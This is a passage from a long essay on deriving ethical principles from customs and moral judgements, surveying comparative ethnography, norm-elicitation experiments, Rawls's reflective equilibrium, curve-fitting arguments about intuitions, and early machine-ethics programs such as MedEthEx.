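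Food preparation gives some of the clearest examples of knowledge that no individual has. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, and leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A cook who stopped there would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong, because the symptoms of chronic poisoning take years to appear.

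But practices also survive because they suit people with the power to enforce them, as Mill objected in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He granted that the general adoption of a practice would be some evidence for it if people had compared it with the alternatives and kept what worked best. But he argued that nobody had ever tried an alternative to men's authority over women. In his view, the practice began because men were physically stronger, and the law then turned that fact into a right.

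Hayek's theory contains a partial reply, since a group should lose members and territory if a rule damages it badly enough. But this process selects for group size and wealth, and a rule can increase both while ruining the lives of a third of the population, as slavery did in several prosperous empires. Hayek saw this difficulty and, remarking that cockroaches have survived too, denied that traditions are good merely because they have survived.

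Conditions also change, and a rule that suited a village of farmers may do harm in a city. In a comment published with *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), a study of morals in 60 societies, the economist Herbert Gintis compares social life to a game whose players keep changing the rules as their material circumstances change. Burke's answer to changing conditions was that tradition creates a presumption, which experience can overturn. He wanted change to be gradual, so that people could observe the effects of one reform before starting another, but he also thought that a state with no means of change had no means of preserving itself.

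India's ban on killing cows tests how strong the presumption is, because scholars have used it on both sides. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in another comment on Curry and colleagues, present the ban as plainly destructive, since the protected herds overgraze the land and people and cattle starve together. The anthropologist Marvin Harris had argued in the 1960s that the ban stops farmers from killing animals they need. Cattle pull the ploughs and supply dung for fuel, and a family that ate its oxen during a drought could not plant when the rain came. Settling the disagreement requires measurements of herds, harvests and diets, and once those are available, the age of the custom adds very little evidence. Tradition is most useful as evidence where a practice's effects are slow and hidden, as with manioc, and where the people it burdens have been free to abandon it.

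### The comparative science of morals

Around 1900 several scholars began to collect customs from all over the world, hoping to make the study of morals a science. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl set out a programme for this in *La Morale et la science des mœurs* (1903). He noticed that moral philosophers of the same period disagree about the foundations of ethics but mostly recommend the same conduct, and inferred that their theories justify a morality they had already taken from their society. He thought that a "normative science" was a contradiction, because science studies what is. He wanted scholars to study moral rules as facts, and thought a practical art might later apply the results, as medicine applies physiology.

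The sociologist Émile Durkheim tried harder than any of the others to derive a standard from facts. He identified moral rules by the sanctions for breaking them, which he could observe. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) he proposed to treat a practice as normal, in the sense that a doctor calls an organ healthy, if it is general among societies of the same type at the same stage of development. He added that in periods of change, habit may keep a practice general after the conditions that produced it have gone, so the investigator has to identify those conditions and check whether they persist. This check answers the objection about changed circumstances fairly well, but it does not answer Mill's objection, because in 1869 the subjection of women was general and the conditions that produced it persisted. Durkheim also needed the normative premise that a society ought to be healthy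 in his sense.

The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner took a more sardonic view. In *Folkways* (1906) he traced customs to the habits people form in meeting their needs. Habits become "mores" when people judge that society's welfare depends on them. He wrote that the mores "can make anything right", but he did not infer that they are wise, and he gave examples of customs that rest on bad reasoning. In one, an epidemic broke out at Molembo, on the west coast of Africa, after a Portuguese man died there, and from then on the inhabitants took every precaution against letting a white man die in their country. Such a custom may last for generations and be evidence only that two events once happened together.

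Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish scholar who did years of fieldwork in Morocco, drew the most explicit relativist conclusion. In *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08) he argued that moral judgements express emotions of approval and indignation, which are impartial, unlike other kinds of liking and resentment. Since emotions are neither true nor false, he concluded that no moral judgement is objectively true. The variety of customs was only part of his argument, and he thought much of that variety came from different beliefs about facts. People who kill their aged parents, for instance, may believe that the dead keep the bodies they die with, and so regard an early death as a kindness. He attributed to moral feeling only the differences that remain when people agree on the facts.

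Other relativists argued more directly from the variety of customs. In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association declared that one society may regard as anti-social what another holds to be a human right. That is a descriptive claim, and one of the two societies could still be mistaken.

Most of these writers collected examples, and a reader could not tell how many counterexamples they had left out. To address this, L. T. Hobhouse, G. C. Wheeler and Morris Ginsberg classified several hundred peoples in *The Material Culture and Social Institutions of the Simpler Peoples* (1915) by how they obtained their food, from the simplest hunters to settled farmers and herders. They then counted how many at each level had public courts, slavery, ranks of nobility and other institutions. Public justice and slavery both became more common as production advanced, so the results only partly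 supported Hobhouse's belief in moral progress.

Counting societies has a weakness, which the statistician Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 when he asked how many entries in a similar table were independent. If ten neighbouring peoples inherited a rule from the same ancestors, they amount to one observation, and a pattern that looks like a law of social development may come from a single historical accident.

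### Seven values in 60 societies, then 256

Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem. They tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, situations where everyone can gain if people act in the right way. They used game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted every society would consider good. These are helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

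They looked for these in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and took 60 societies from six regions. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. Two of the authors read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. At first the two sets of codes matched in 87% of decisions. This figure overstates how reliable the coding was, because most paragraphs don't mention most of the seven, and coders would often agree by chance that one was absent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 overall and only 0.14 for fairness. The coders then discussed every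 discrepancy until they agreed.

In 961 of the 962 observations in the final count, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief fears no one. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

The result is strong evidence against John Locke's claim that almost every rule of virtue is condemned by some society, but weaker evidence that all seven values are universal. The coders found fairness in only 9 societies, and they found more values where the archive had more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43), so nobody can tell whether a society lacked a value or ethnographers just didn't report it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists such patchy data among the standing biases of research on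 coded ethnographies. Coders were also told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so an ethnographer's choice of phrase could determine the coding.

A further difficulty is that a defender of the theory can explain almost any awkward custom as a conflict between its seven values, which include bravery and deference. Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn a cooperative act when it obstructs some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. They explain the Chuuk exception in the same way, as respect for property giving way to respect for toughness. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected instead that much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation, since people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and resent a punch in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge a blow by its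 context, condemning battery, which breaks cooperation, and approving of punishment, which protects it. They conceded that sexual morality still lacks a good explanation.

For the rules question, the main gap is how much weight each society gives to each value. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, and that some put revenge above peace within the group, but their method could not measure this. Two societies that share all seven values can still disagree about whether to report a brother who steals, because they rank family and group differently.

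Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They compiled a dictionary for each value, with entries such as "alliance" for the group and "split the difference" for fairness, and calculated what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from that dictionary. Then they checked the results against the earlier hand-coding of the original 60 societies.

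| Percentage of societies with the value | Hand-coded (60) | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The word counts agreed with the hand-coding of paragraphs about 80% of the time. Of 2,436 paragraphs, people had marked 138 as showing family values. The word count flagged 110 of these, but also 469 others. A program that always answered "no family values" would have been right 94% of the time without finding any of the 138. Kappa for the seven values ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. Alfano and colleagues argue that the overestimate is roughly the same in both groups of societies, so the true frequencies are probably similar too. This is reasonable,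 but, as they acknowledge, a word count gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score.

Their spot checks of the texts are in some ways more instructive than the counts. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and admire healers instead. Pashtun parents encourage their children to steal from other houses. One observer of the Navajo reports that they insist on repaying every debt, while another reports that they recognise no moral obligation to return a favour. Either one observer misunderstood something or the two met different Navajo, and a database that records one verdict per society would show neither possibility.

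Both projects looked only for values that their authors had chosen in advance. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead starts from traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment and tries to derive the categories from them. Even universal approval of an act would leave open whether it is right, as Hogan (2025) accepts for universals of ethics in *Blog for February 2025*.

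### What people do and what they approve of

Ethnographers report conduct and opinion together, though they often diverge. International lawyers have long had to separate the two. The International Court of Justice applies custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law", so a state that relies on a custom must show both that states behave in a certain way and that they believe the law requires it. In 1969 Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to divide the seabed of the North Sea by a line equally distant from each coast. They cited some fifteen cases in which states had drawn such lines, but the Court was not persuaded, because nothing showed that those states had felt bound to do so. It noted that states also follow diplomatic ceremony almost without exception, but out of courtesy or convenience. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States,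 it added that a rule can survive violations if states treat them as violations or excuse them by appeal to exceptions in the rule itself.

Economists have found a way to measure what people approve of separately from what they do. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, described choices to 199 people and asked them to rate each option from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned a $5 or $10 bonus if their rating of a randomly selected option matched the most common answer in their session. This gave them an incentive to report the answer they expected from others, whatever their own opinion.

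The choices came from the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In the giving version the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the taking version each starts with $5 and the decider may give or take. The possible final amounts are exactly the same. Krupka and Weber scored the ratings from −1 to 1, and then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. They assumed that a person's utility from an option is

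u = βπ + γN,

where π is the money the decider ends up with, N is the average rating, and β and γ are the weights on each. The weights that best fitted the choices were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. An option with a higher u is one that people should choose more often.

| Decider ends with | N, giving | N, taking | u, giving | u, taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 | 4.43 | 4.00 |
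| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 4.20 | 3.77 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 4.90 | 5.01 |

Under the weights, keeping everything scores highest in the giving version and an equal split scores highest in the taking version, though the money is identical. People's actual choices followed the same pattern. In the giving version, 16 people kept everything and 8 split equally, compared with 16 and 18 in the taking version. The weights also imply that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Data from an earlier experiment gave $5.68, while another gave $2.67.

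In the giving version, 82% of raters called keeping everything very inappropriate, yet twice as many people kept everything as split equally. Anyone who inferred the norm from this behaviour would have wrongly concluded that keeping everything was more appropriate than splitting equally.

The way raters are paid limits the method. If most people privately reject a norm but believe that everyone else accepts it, the raters will still report the norm. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found such a case in 2020. Most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women's right to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men agreed. Raters' own interests seem to matter less. In a follow-up study, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) obtained stable ratings across deciders, recipients and uninvolved people.

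The largest recent survey also measured approval and practice separately, by asking some participants how appropriate an act was and others how common it was. Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and colleagues, in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), questioned 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 acts in 10 situations, such as singing in a library or crying at a party. The average age was 27 and more than half were students, so the answers may not represent whole populations. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities between societies as much greater than the differences.

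Eriksson and colleagues explained the differences between societies by how far each puts care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that do so more tend to be more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. Assuming that the world is moving towards care and liberty, the researchers predicted that vulgar behaviour would have become more acceptable over the past twenty years. In the 26 societies with earlier data, norms had loosened overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. A rule that described the differences between societies quite well had therefore failed to predict how norms about vulgar behaviour would change within them. Barksdale, in *We're Getting More Tolerant*, reports the suggestion that people still judge some vulgar acts inappropriate, but now because the acts make others uncomfortable rather than because they are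 indecent.

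## Moral judgements as data for ethical theory, from 1951

### Rawls's competent judges

The surveys of norms included answers from anyone willing to give them. In 1951 the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a more selective method that uses only the verdicts that people of good judgement give under good conditions.

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide, at least in some cases, which of several conflicting interests should come first. If there is, he argued, ethics is objective in the same sense as science, even if moral codes differ from place to place and emotions cause our moral judgements. He modelled his method on inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. Logicians look for rules that match the inferences careful people already accept, and Rawls proposed to look for moral principles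 in the same way.

He first defined a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows what we can reasonably expect an average person to know, and knows the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, meaning willing to follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider, and allow for personal bias. The judge must understand the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and consider each one as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

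None of these requirements mentions the judge's moral opinions. Rawls left them out on purpose, because he wanted the fact that competent judges seem to apply a principle to count in its favour. If he had defined competent judges as people who apply that principle, the argument would have been circular.

The next step is to select among these people's verdicts. Rawls called a judgement *considered* if it meets seven conditions:

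1. The judge will not suffer for giving it.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it.
3. It concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not very difficult one.
4. The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned.
5. The judge feels certain of it.
6. Competent judges at other times and places give the same verdict on similar cases.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

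The seventh condition again prevents circularity, since verdicts that a utilitarian deduces from utilitarianism cannot test it. The third excludes imaginary cases, including the runaway trolley cases that later philosophers relied on heavily. The sixth makes the data more reliable but less informative. A case like the accidental collision can distinguish between rival rules, but Rawls would have excluded it if competent judges disagreed about it.

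He then looked for an *explication* of the considered judgements, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consciously and consistently to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles should be few, cover all the considered judgements, and use words that an average person can understand. Rawls stressed that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. In Quine's terms, it must fit the judges' verdicts but need not guide them, so even a perfect explication would leave the rules question open. However, Rawls later compared the task to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar.

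Matching the judgements is only one of Rawls's four tests. Competent judges should also come to accept the principle freely, after discussing it and comparing it with their own judgements. It should settle questions that trouble them, such as when punishment is justified, in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable. Rawls likened this to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts unknown when it was formulated. Lastly, when the principle conflicts with their own judgements, the judges should sometimes give up the judgement and keep the principle. For example, people often blame others for traits that no choice could have changed. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, many withdraw the judgement and keep the rule.

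Rawls offered seven principles of justice as a first attempt. One of them forbids denying a person's claim unless there is good evidence that satisfying it would substantially interfere with someone else's. The Inquisition argued that heretics led other people to damnation, but it had no evidence that met the standards of inductive logic, so its persecution of them was unjust under this principle. This was an easy case for readers in 1951. Rawls collected no judgements and reported no case in which his principles failed, so the paper describes a test without carrying it out. Seventy years later, the method used to build Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts, drew on Rawls's paper.

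### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed the idea that principles can correct judgements. A person starts from considered judgements and looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, the person changes one or the other until they agree, a state Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman had earlier described a similar process for logic, in which we amend a rule if it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule we refuse to amend.

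Suppose a woman thinks she must save a child drowning in front of her, even if it ruins an expensive coat, but need not give the price of the coat to save a child abroad. She looks for a principle that separates the cases, and the only one she finds is that distance matters. If she cannot believe this, she may conclude that she was wrong about the child abroad. Or she may decide that a principle requiring her to give whenever she could save a life is too demanding, and look for another difference between the cases.

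According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is now dominant in moral and political philosophy. It allows more data than the 1951 version did, since people may use general convictions as well as judgements about particular cases. Rawls treated even the strongest convictions, such as those against religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed.

In a *narrow* equilibrium, a person matches principles to existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls recommended a *wide* one, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Norman Daniels, who developed this version, added that the background theories should not rest on the same judgements as the principles, because they would then add no support for the principles. Nobody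 could consider every principle and argument, and Rawls compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals.

### Prejudice and psychology

Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* sets out the main attacks on the method. R. M. Hare argued in 1973 that people's moral judgements can test only "anthropological theories" about what people think they ought to do. Peter Singer asked in 1974 why we should trust our moral judgements instead of assuming that they come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that some group once needed to survive. He added that two societies with different judgements could arrive at different theories without either being wrong. Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that a firm conviction has no better standing than a fiction, and that the search for equilibrium may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

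Hare is right about anyone who studies other people. A researcher who finds principles that fit a town's judgements has a theory about the town. But someone who applies the method to their own convictions starts from the normative claim "slavery is wrong", not from the fact that they believe it, so they do not derive an "ought" from an "is". Their conclusion still depends on their convictions, which was Brandt's complaint.

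In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defended Rawls by pointing out that Rawls uses only judgements on which competent judges agree, and argued that any justification must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. This is a fair answer to the charge that Rawls relied on his own intuitions, but it does not protect against a prejudice that all the judges share.

Defenders of wide equilibrium have a better answer, which is that the background theories include findings from psychology and history, and if these give us reason to distrust a judgement, we can revise it or leave it out. Singer's later work shows how this might be done. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five, but permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one. Singer suggested in 2005 that we recoil from the push because our ancestors evolved when people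 could kill only at close range, and he argued that how old a method of killing is makes no moral difference. The second claim is a moral judgement, so he was using one moral judgement, along with a psychological claim, to correct another.

In practice, such corrections may be hard to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. It also discusses the objection that a person who firmly believed in killing at random could also reach equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon responds that a conscientious search does not guarantee justified principles. We would still have to find out where that person's choices differed from ours and ask which were better.

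Singer eventually accepted wide equilibrium, if it is wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he complained that it was then no longer a distinctive method. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, replies that it still rules out treating some beliefs as beyond question, as Descartes seems to have done. The method is therefore not empty, but it does not help two people who are open to argument and still disagree.

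### A computer model of the method

Part of the trouble was that nobody had described the method exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a computer program. Its raw material is a fixed pool of sentences, together with the logical relations between them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences the agent accepts, and the agent's *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how good a combination is:

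- *account* (A) is higher the more closely the implications of the theory match the commitments
- *systematicity* (S) is higher when few principles have many implications
- *faithfulness* (F) is higher the more of the initial commitments the agent has kept

The overall score is a weighted sum, which in the main examples was

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F.

The program chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

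In one example, the pool has seven sentences and their negations, and the agent starts with five commitments. One principle implies four of them and has no bearing on the fifth. The agent can drop the fifth, keep it as an unexplained extra, or add it to the theory as a second principle. Under the formulas of Beisbart and colleagues, each option lowers one of the three scores by (1/7)², about 0.02, if the agent also accepts everything else the principle implies.

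| What the agent does with the fifth judgement | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Keeps it unexplained | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Makes it a second principle | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.989 |

The agent drops the judgement because faithfulness has the smallest weight. If faithfulness had the largest weight, dropping the judgement would be the worst of the three options. So whether the method is too conservative, as Brandt and others objected, depends on the weights. Philosophers had hardly discussed what those weights should be.

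Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and that no step lowers Z. In 500 runs with random initial commitments, 95% ended in a state with the highest possible Z, and in 75% of those the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. Reaching the highest Z is not evidence that a state is morally correct, because the program treats sentences as symbols without meaning and would handle a racist's commitments in the same way.

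Later work has made these results look less general. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the model and three variants under many more conditions. Their results varied so much with the weights and the size of the pool that they drew no general conclusion about how well the model performs.

Simulations also give some support to Singer's point about the two societies. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe simulations by Freivogel in which agents with different initial views seldom reached the same final view, though their views moved closer together and contradicted each other less often. With a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. In their later simulations,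 groups were more likely to agree if their members told one another their verdicts. But this agreement is weaker evidence than O'Neil needs, because the agents no longer judge independently.

### Fitting curves to intuitions

A scientist with inaccurate measurements also has to choose between matching every observation and keeping a simple theory. Suppose a plant grows exactly 1 cm a day. On days 1 to 4 its height is 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, but a gardener mistakenly records 1, 3, 2 and 4. The best-fitting straight line misses all four recorded points. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, goes through every one. On day 5 the plant is 5 cm tall, but the line predicts 4.5 cm and the curve predicts 15 cm. The curve has overfitted, because it matched the gardener's mistakes as well as the growth.

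If ethics is compared to curve fitting, judgements about cases are the points and principles are the curves. Each exception a philosopher adds to fit an awkward case is like another adjustable number in the curve. The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, concluded that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler and less dependent on context our principles should be. He thought this might, but need not, lead all the way to utilitarianism.

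In *Minimal Morality*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked what we should believe if our moral intuitions were extremely unreliable. He thought they were in fact quite unreliable, since they change with the wording of a case and differ between people and cultures. He proposed trusting only the simplest pattern in them, that it is usually fine for people to do what gets them what they want if nobody else cares. He derived something close to the economist's standard of efficiency from this pattern. One reader objected that his examples, such as picking up a dropped pencil, are hardly moral cases. Another wrote that intuitions can't have an error rate unless there is an objectively right answer.

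Nicholas Beckstead worked out the argument about noise more fully in his 2013 doctoral thesis, which Sevilla (2019), in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, condenses. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a *prior*, an estimate made before looking at the data, and adjusts it by an amount that depends on how reliable the data are. Suppose we rate how wrong an act is on a scale where 0 means not wrong at all. A simple principle that we find plausible puts the act at 0, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 1. Our intuition about the act puts it at 4, with a standard deviation of s. If both errors follow a bell curve, we should weight each number by one over the square of its standard deviation, which gives

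estimate = (0 × 1/1² + 4 × 1/s²) / (1/1² + 1/s²) = 4 / (1 + s²).

If s is 1, the estimate is 2, halfway between the principle and the intuition. If s is 3, the estimate is 0.4, and the intuition has little effect.

More data can help. If nine people each have an intuition of 4, with independent errors of standard deviation 3, their average has a standard deviation of only 3/√9 = 1, and the estimate goes back up to 2. But if the error comes from an upbringing they all share, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the estimate would stay at 0.4 even with a million people.

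Beckstead gave three kinds of evidence that moral intuitions contain a lot of error. Confident people used to accept slavery and the subjection of women. Psychologists have found many biases in judgement. Philosophers have found sets of judgements that cannot all be true, even though they felt sure of each one. This last kind is particularly useful because it shows that there is a mistake even when we don't know which judgement is wrong. It is also a partial answer to the reader who asked Hanson for a standard, because contradictions give us a minimum for the amount of error, if there are right answers at all.

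Beckstead concluded that a few counterexamples should not make us reject a theory that otherwise does well. For example, egalitarianism implies that making the rich poorer is in one way good even when nobody benefits, and he considered this weak evidence against it. But the arithmetic depends on the prior, and in ethics the prior also comes partly from intuition. Beckstead allowed it to include hunches, such as that utilitarianism seems elegant. Simplicity is not enough to choose a principle, because "produce as much pain as possible" is as simple as "produce as much pleasure as possible". We reject the first because of the sort of intuitions that he and Hanson wanted to discount.

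### Moral overfitting

In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Audrey Powers applies the worry about curves to how philosophers now work. Powers first distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A moral law, on the usual view, is an exceptionless principle that helps to *make* acts right or wrong. A moral model only predicts whether an act is right or wrong from a description of it, and may be simplified or even partly false. Biologists may have no exceptionless laws of cell membranes, but they do have a model that predicts what will pass through one. Similarly, a utilitarian who believes that the right act is the one with the best actual results can use "choose the act with the best foreseeable results" as a model. Powers assumes that moral facts exist and wants models to predict them, whereas most models that psychologists and computer scientists build predict people's moral judgements.

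The main example of overfitting comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but who also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. The principle makes no distinction between men and women. To reconcile it with the customs of eighteenth-century Prussia, one has to add a special clause about husbands. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned in this way, only that the resulting model is overfitted, and finds four faults in such models:

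1. Their builders add parts for no reason except to match the data.
2. They can be made to fit anything, so a good fit is uninformative.
3. They predict new cases badly. The clause about husbands, for instance, suggests that unequal pay and unequal rights in public life are acceptable too.
4. They accommodate bad data as readily as good, so they do not help anyone to detect bad data.

Powers thinks philosophers still run this risk, because they normally revise a principle whenever it conflicts with their intuition about a new case. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases, many with variations of their own. Work on self-defence and moral responsibility has produced similarly intricate examples.

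Powers thinks some of the scientist's remedies are unsuitable for ethics. Scientists hold back part of their data for testing, but Powers doubts that ethics has enough good data to spare and asks how we would choose which to hold back. Simplicity can only break ties between models, since a more complicated model may explain more. A majority vote among models would be absurd in hard cases, where the models give different answers to the very question we want to settle.

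Powers proposes instead that we revise a model mainly in response to cases that one simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates the cases of the diverted trolley and the man on the footbridge. Powers is less sure that it covers Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. If a model produces a strange result for that case, perhaps we should leave the model unchanged and stop testing it on such cases. Powers offers this as advice and does not say how complicated a rule may become.

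### Checking predictions without moral facts

Powers concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how, or even whether, we could know that a model's predictions match the moral facts, and sets the problem aside. That is hard to do, since overfitting is bad mainly because it makes predictions worse. We know that 15 cm is a bad prediction because we can measure the plant on day 5.

If we check against people's judgements instead, the Kantian example gives the wrong result. Suppose we have 1,000 verdicts on marriage from Kant's contemporaries, 950 of which approve of the husband's authority. We set 200 aside at random and fit our rules to the rest. A rule without the clause about husbands will match about 10 of the 200, and a rule with it about 190, so the ordinary statistical test would count the clause as an improvement, not as overfitting. Testing on new cases exposes a model that has copied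 accidental errors, but not an error that the test cases share. Powers does say that the best diagnosis of Kant's model is simply that inequality between men and women is wrong, which is a moral judgement that counting parameters cannot replace.

The proposed remedy has a similar difficulty. In the Tractor Case someone can still harm one person to save many, so a critic could say that Powers's simple rule generates the case. Unusual cases also often distinguish rival rules, as the accidental collision and the poisoning by post did, so a philosopher who ignores them may not be testing a model fairly. Powers accepts part of this, and says that anyone looking for exceptionless laws must take the Tractor Case into account.

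Holding back data for testing is more useful than Powers allows when the aim is to predict judgements. We can choose the test cases at random, and researchers can now collect judgements by the thousand. When the aim is to find moral facts, the closest substitute for held-back data may be Rawls's demand that a principle settle new disputes to the satisfaction of competent judges, since a principle can fail that test. Most of Kant's contemporaries would presumably have been satisfied with the clause about husbands. Rawls could reply that they were not competent, because they did not weigh a wife's interests as if they were their own. But then his definition of a competent judge is less neutral than he made it sound, because it already assumes that her interests deserve the same care as her husband's.

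## Early programs that inferred principles from judged cases, from 1970

### Doctors' implicit utilities

Rawls wanted principles that match the verdicts of competent judges, but he left philosophers to find them by reflection. From 1970, a few researchers tried to calculate them instead.

In *The Estimation of the Implicit Utilities of Medical Consultants* (1970), the physician W. I. Card and the statistician I. J. Good proposed using senior doctors' decisions to infer how good or bad the doctors consider various outcomes. The doctors say what they would do in a series of described cases, without having to put a number on any outcome. The researcher then looks for the utilities that would make those decisions the best ones.

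An invented example with two bad outcomes shows the idea. A patient may have a disease that an operation would cure. If the doctor operates and the patient turns out to be healthy, the loss of utility is a. If she doesn't operate and the patient turns out to be ill, the loss is b. When the chance of disease is p, operating has an expected loss of (1 − p)a and waiting has an expected loss of pb. The two are equal when

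b / a = (1 − p) / p.

Suppose the doctor operates whenever the chance of disease is above 10% and waits when it is below. Then b / a = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so she implicitly treats a missed disease as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

But her decisions depend on her beliefs as well as her utilities. If the researcher tells her that the chance is 10% but she distrusts the test and thinks it is 20%, the true ratio is 4. The method also assumes that one set of utilities lies behind all her decisions. The people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had no such set, since they changed their choice when the wording changed from "saved" to "die".

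In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good extended the idea to the whole of ethics. He imagined giving a machine many examples of ethical discussion and of behaviour that people call ethical. The machine would use these to form one or more consistent general theories, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Good expected the result to be a form of utilitarianism. His guess about the data is doubtful, since most people reject some utilitarian conclusions, such as that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. A machine could discard these rejections as errors, as Hanson and Beckstead later suggested, or keep them and build a more complicated theory. Both theories could be consistent, so Good's requirement of consistency does not determine which one the machine would form.

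### MedEthEx

The programs that researchers actually built were much narrower in scope. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with Jeremy, a program that performs a simplified version of Bentham's sum. They then turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no procedure beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

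MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction). The program then uses the differences between the two actions' scores.

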